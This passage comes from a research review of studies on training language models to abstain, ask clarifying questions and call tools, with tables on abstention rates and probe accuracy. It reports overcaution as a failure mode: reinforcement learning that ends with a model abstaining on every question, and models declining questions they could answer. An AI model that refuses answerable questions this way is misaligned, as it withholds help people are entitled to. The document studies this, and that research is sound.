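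The researchers had worried that training would teach surface cues that fail on new topics. In a sense it did, since accuracy tracking did not transfer. They compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched a model do many sums and knows which kinds it gets wrong. Consistency tracking, which uses a property of the model's own output, appeared early in training and transferred to every dataset.

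The extra output was at the end of the network, so it may have just been reading the answer the model was about to give. To test this, the researchers retrained all the models with the output in the middle of the network. The output still tracked consistency, but it mostly stopped tracking accuracy on sums. The correlation with distance also fell from 0.49 to 0.07, so distance alone doesn't determine which signal a model uses.

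A threshold on such an estimate would help with questions on which the model's answers vary, but on a new topic it would miss many errors that the model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues' probes had the same weakness without any such training, and so did Koriat and Goldsmith's students on the deceptive questions.

### A decision tied to its wording

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide when to answer, rather than training its estimate of whether it would be right. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The model learned to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded that threshold, using a recalibrated P(True) as the estimate. Moon then tested the model on thresholds that had not appeared in training.

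| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model answered more questions at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.3, whereas a model that applied the threshold would answer the most questions at 0.3. At 0.75, it abstained on 94–95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated chance of being correct above 0.75. Poor estimates can't explain these abstentions, because the estimates were above the threshold.

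The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94%. Moon also described the same payoffs as penalties for errors, with implied thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8. The model then answered 32–42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

Training on four thresholds instead of two solved part of this problem. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 it scored higher than it would have by never answering. But asking for a short reply still raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93%. Moon trained this version only once and on more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all the improvement.

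Moon also checked whether the first version had learned anything about itself. It was better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on surface features, but no better than one based on how often other models got each question right. A copy trained on a different model's labels did just as well. Moon concludes that OLMo had learned which questions are hard in general. In a smaller test, though, Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better when trained on its own labels than on another model's.

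An external threshold can also fail to transfer. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it to decide which questions to answer on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, across 12 versions of small models. At a threshold of 0.75, this policy answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than never answering. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the policy too cautious instead. The same recalibrated score can therefore correspond to different accuracy on two sets of trivia questions.

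### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning lets a model try answering and abstaining and rewards it according to the outcome. The size of the reward for abstaining acts much like a threshold. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes this explicit by giving the model an action that ends its reply for a fixed reward. Developers adjust that reward to control how often the model abstains.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" to medical exam questions. Granite 3.3 2B never abstained when the reward was −0.5, abstained on 7% of questions at −0.25, and on all of them at 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on only 41%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions. Granite may have lacked a signal for which questions it could answer, in which case always abstaining can earn the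 most reward. Or its training may have settled on always abstaining even though a better policy was available.

*KARL* (2026) explains how that can happen. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstaining scores highest whenever none of the attempts is right. Early in training, these cases have the most influence on what the model learns about abstention, so it abstains more and more. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and learning stops. The model can end up abstaining on everything before it has explored which questions it can answer. *KARL* also reports that abstention disappears entirely if training rewards only right answers.

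Training can make a model abstain more selectively when some of the training questions have no answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before they reply. With no unanswerable questions in training, an agent abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 47.2% right, averaged over three benchmarks. With 20% unanswerable questions, it abstained on 29.3% and got 42.5% right. Choosing the additional abstentions at random would have lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but accuracy fell by less than 5. Training may also have changed how well the agent searches, so abstention may not explain the whole difference.

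Imitation gave weaker results in the same study. The share of example abstentions in the training data rose from 10% to 30%, but the agents still abstained on only 11–13% of test questions.

Rewarding a model for abstaining requires a way to check whether it should have abstained. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that a growing group of studies that use such rewards all rely on tasks where a program can verify the answer or where a premise is objectively missing. Some of what models learn does transfer between tasks of this kind. Song and colleagues' models, which learned to abstain on altered competition problems, also abstained on most of the unanswerable problems in a separate, easier set.

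It is hard to predict whether a given model will apply what it learned in training to new tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which is about reasoning and not abstention, gave a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model the same maths training. Both improved at maths, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

### Learning to ask

The best evidence that help-seeking transfers to new tasks comes from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train two 27-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, to ask about vague requests. Before training, both asked in fewer than 3% of cases on the paper's own benchmark. After training on vague requests, and without further training, they made substantial gains on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and clear gains on MultiWOZ, where a model has to complete tasks in conversation.

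This is evidence against a habit limited to the wording of the training requests, but a general increase in asking could explain part of it. One AmbigQA measure is the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asks for clarification, so a model that always asks would score 100%. The other, F1 over ambiguous and clear questions, penalises needless requests for clarification but can still be fairly high for a model that always asks. On MultiWOZ, success also depends on how well the model carries out the task afterwards.

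Training can improve what a model asks as well as whether it asks. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) took a model trained to ask questions and tested it on new customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with a simulated customer. The share of its questions that retrieved a record needed for the task was 18.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than for the same model given only a prompt. The trained model asked slightly fewer questions, so the gain can't come from asking more often.

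Imitation again did worse than reinforcement learning in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025). On a writing task with incomplete instructions, a Qwen2.5 model scored 0.50 before training, 0.46 after imitating example conversations and 0.65 after reinforcement learning. Imitation gives a model examples of questions but no feedback on whether its own questions are useful.

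These three papers evaluate behaviour, so they don't show what changed inside the models. A model that asks more often on a new task may have a better internal signal of not knowing, a lower threshold for asking, or both.

### Needing a calculator and not using it

Calling a tool is a simple form of help-seeking for agents, since there is no risk of a calculator misinterpreting the question. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and on 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool on a question if that model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

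| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | Facts: called when needed | Facts: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |

Llama 3.1 8B did not use the calculator on about three-quarters of the problems where it needed one. Llama 3.2 3B used it more often on problems it could reliably solve alone than on problems where it needed help.

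Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool. For two of the models, a program then forced a tool call when the probe indicated need and blocked one otherwise. On arithmetic problems outside the probe's training data, mismatches between Llama 3.1 8B's need for a tool and its action fell from 37.8% to 14.8%. The second figure is the probe's own error rate, because the probe's output alone determined when the model called the tool.

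For Qwen3 8B, mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but this is weaker evidence than the Llama 3.1 8B result that a useful signal went unused. Qwen needed the calculator on only 14.5% of the problems, so a rule never to call it would have achieved most of the improvement. The same rule would have left Llama with about 41% mismatches.

Cheng and colleagues attribute most mismatches to the step from recognising need to acting on it, because the probe was usually right when the action was wrong. But a fairly accurate probe would produce that pattern almost automatically. The pattern also doesn't show that the model had access to what the probe read. In arithmetic, as they acknowledge, difficulty is visible in the expression itself, so a classifier that saw only the numbers and operators might do nearly as well. Need was harder to read from the hidden states on the factual questions,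 where the wording gives little indication of it.

One of their results does favour a failed decision over a weak signal as the explanation, because many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1. In Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of questions about passages, by contrast, the failures were in the uncertain middle of the range.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar result in six models, where probes predicted the need for a tool with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. It tries to use this signal to improve decisions by inserting a short sentence into the model's output.

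A mismatch doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model that solves a problem nine times out of ten without the calculator counts as needing it by this definition, but will usually answer correctly without it. And if calls take almost no time or compute, Qwen3 8B's many unneeded ones did little harm.

### Finding the step that failed

If a model has learned to abstain or ask on one task but fails to do so on another, a researcher with labelled questions from the new task could take four measurements on the trained model.

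| Measurement on the new task | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe refitted on the new task | Near chance | The signal is missing |
| Frozen probe from the old task | Fails, although the refitted probe works | The signal has moved |
| Frozen probe compared with behaviour | Probe ranks well, but the model answers anyway | The threshold or the link is at fault |
| Behaviour under a new prompt or threshold | The model abstains or asks on the right questions | The link was intact |

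None of these results is conclusive on its own. Before concluding that the signal is missing, researchers should try several layers and a more flexible classifier than a linear probe. If the probe succeeds, they should test a text-only classifier on the same questions. In Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, where frozen probes failed and refitted ones worked, a text-only classifier did about as well as the refitted probes.

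A frozen probe can also fail when nothing in the model has changed. It may have learned the wording of the dataset it was trained on, as probes trained on SelfAware probably have.

To tell whether the problem is the threshold or the link between the signal and the decision, a researcher can measure the model's probability of abstaining as well as its choice. If that probability is 0.3 on unanswerable questions and 0.05 on answerable ones, the model never abstains when it picks its likeliest reply, but the signal clearly affects the decision, and a lower threshold would fix the problem. If the probability is 0.05 on both, changing the threshold can't help.

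A repair has to make the model decline questions it can't answer while still answering those it can. Moon's request for a short reply changed the model's behaviour enormously, but by making it answer nearly everything. A new prompt may also make the signal clearer, so researchers should run the probe under both the old and new prompts, as Slobodkin and colleagues did with and without their hint.

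### One failure, step by step

Luo and colleagues compare fixed directions with judgements trained into Qwen2.5 7B's weights, and report numbers for most of these steps. The table shows the results of training a model on a curated version of MuSiQue to judge whether passages were enough to answer a question, then testing it on SQuAD 2.0. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 |
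|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 58.9% | 85.6% |
| Model trained on MuSiQue | 94.2% | 67.7% |
| Direction found on SQuAD 2.0 | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| Direction found on MuSiQue | 79.3% | 85.0% |

The trained model did far better than the untrained one on MuSiQue and 18 points worse on SQuAD 2.0.

A missing signal is unlikely to be the cause, because a direction found on SQuAD 2.0 classified 85.6% of its questions correctly. The signal doesn't seem to have moved between the two datasets either, because the direction found on MuSiQue scored 85.0% on SQuAD 2.0 with a reset threshold. The remaining possible causes are the threshold and the link. The link worked before training, since the untrained model was right 85.6% of the time when asked the same question in the same words.

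The threshold alone could account for a drop of this size. With its original threshold, Lavi and colleagues' MuSiQue direction detected only 18.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, so its accuracy on a balanced set could have been at most 59%. That direction came from a different model, but the change of task was the same. Luo and colleagues reset the threshold for the direction but not for the trained model, so their comparison can't rule out this explanation. If the threshold caused the drop, the trained model's errors should be mostly wrongly accepted passages or mostly wrongly rejected ones.

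A larger gap in the diagnosis is that both directions come from the untrained model's hidden states. Training changed the weights, so it may also have weakened or moved the signal in the trained copy. To find out, a researcher would have to fit a new direction to the trained copy's hidden states on SQuAD 2.0 and also test the old direction on them.

Luo and colleagues tested four models. In all of them, trained judgements lost an average of 13.5 to 24.6 points when moved to a new dataset, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the directions.

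No published study appears to have measured both the signal of not knowing and the decision to act on it in the same trained model on the same new task, with hidden states read before and after training. Yax and colleagues measured detection in models that could no longer answer, and the research on rewarded asking measured behaviour. Kamiński and colleagues measured both steps on new kinds of question, but in models they had not trained to abstain or ask. The existing evidence therefore can't establish how often trained help-seeking fails to carry over because of the signal and how often because of the decision.
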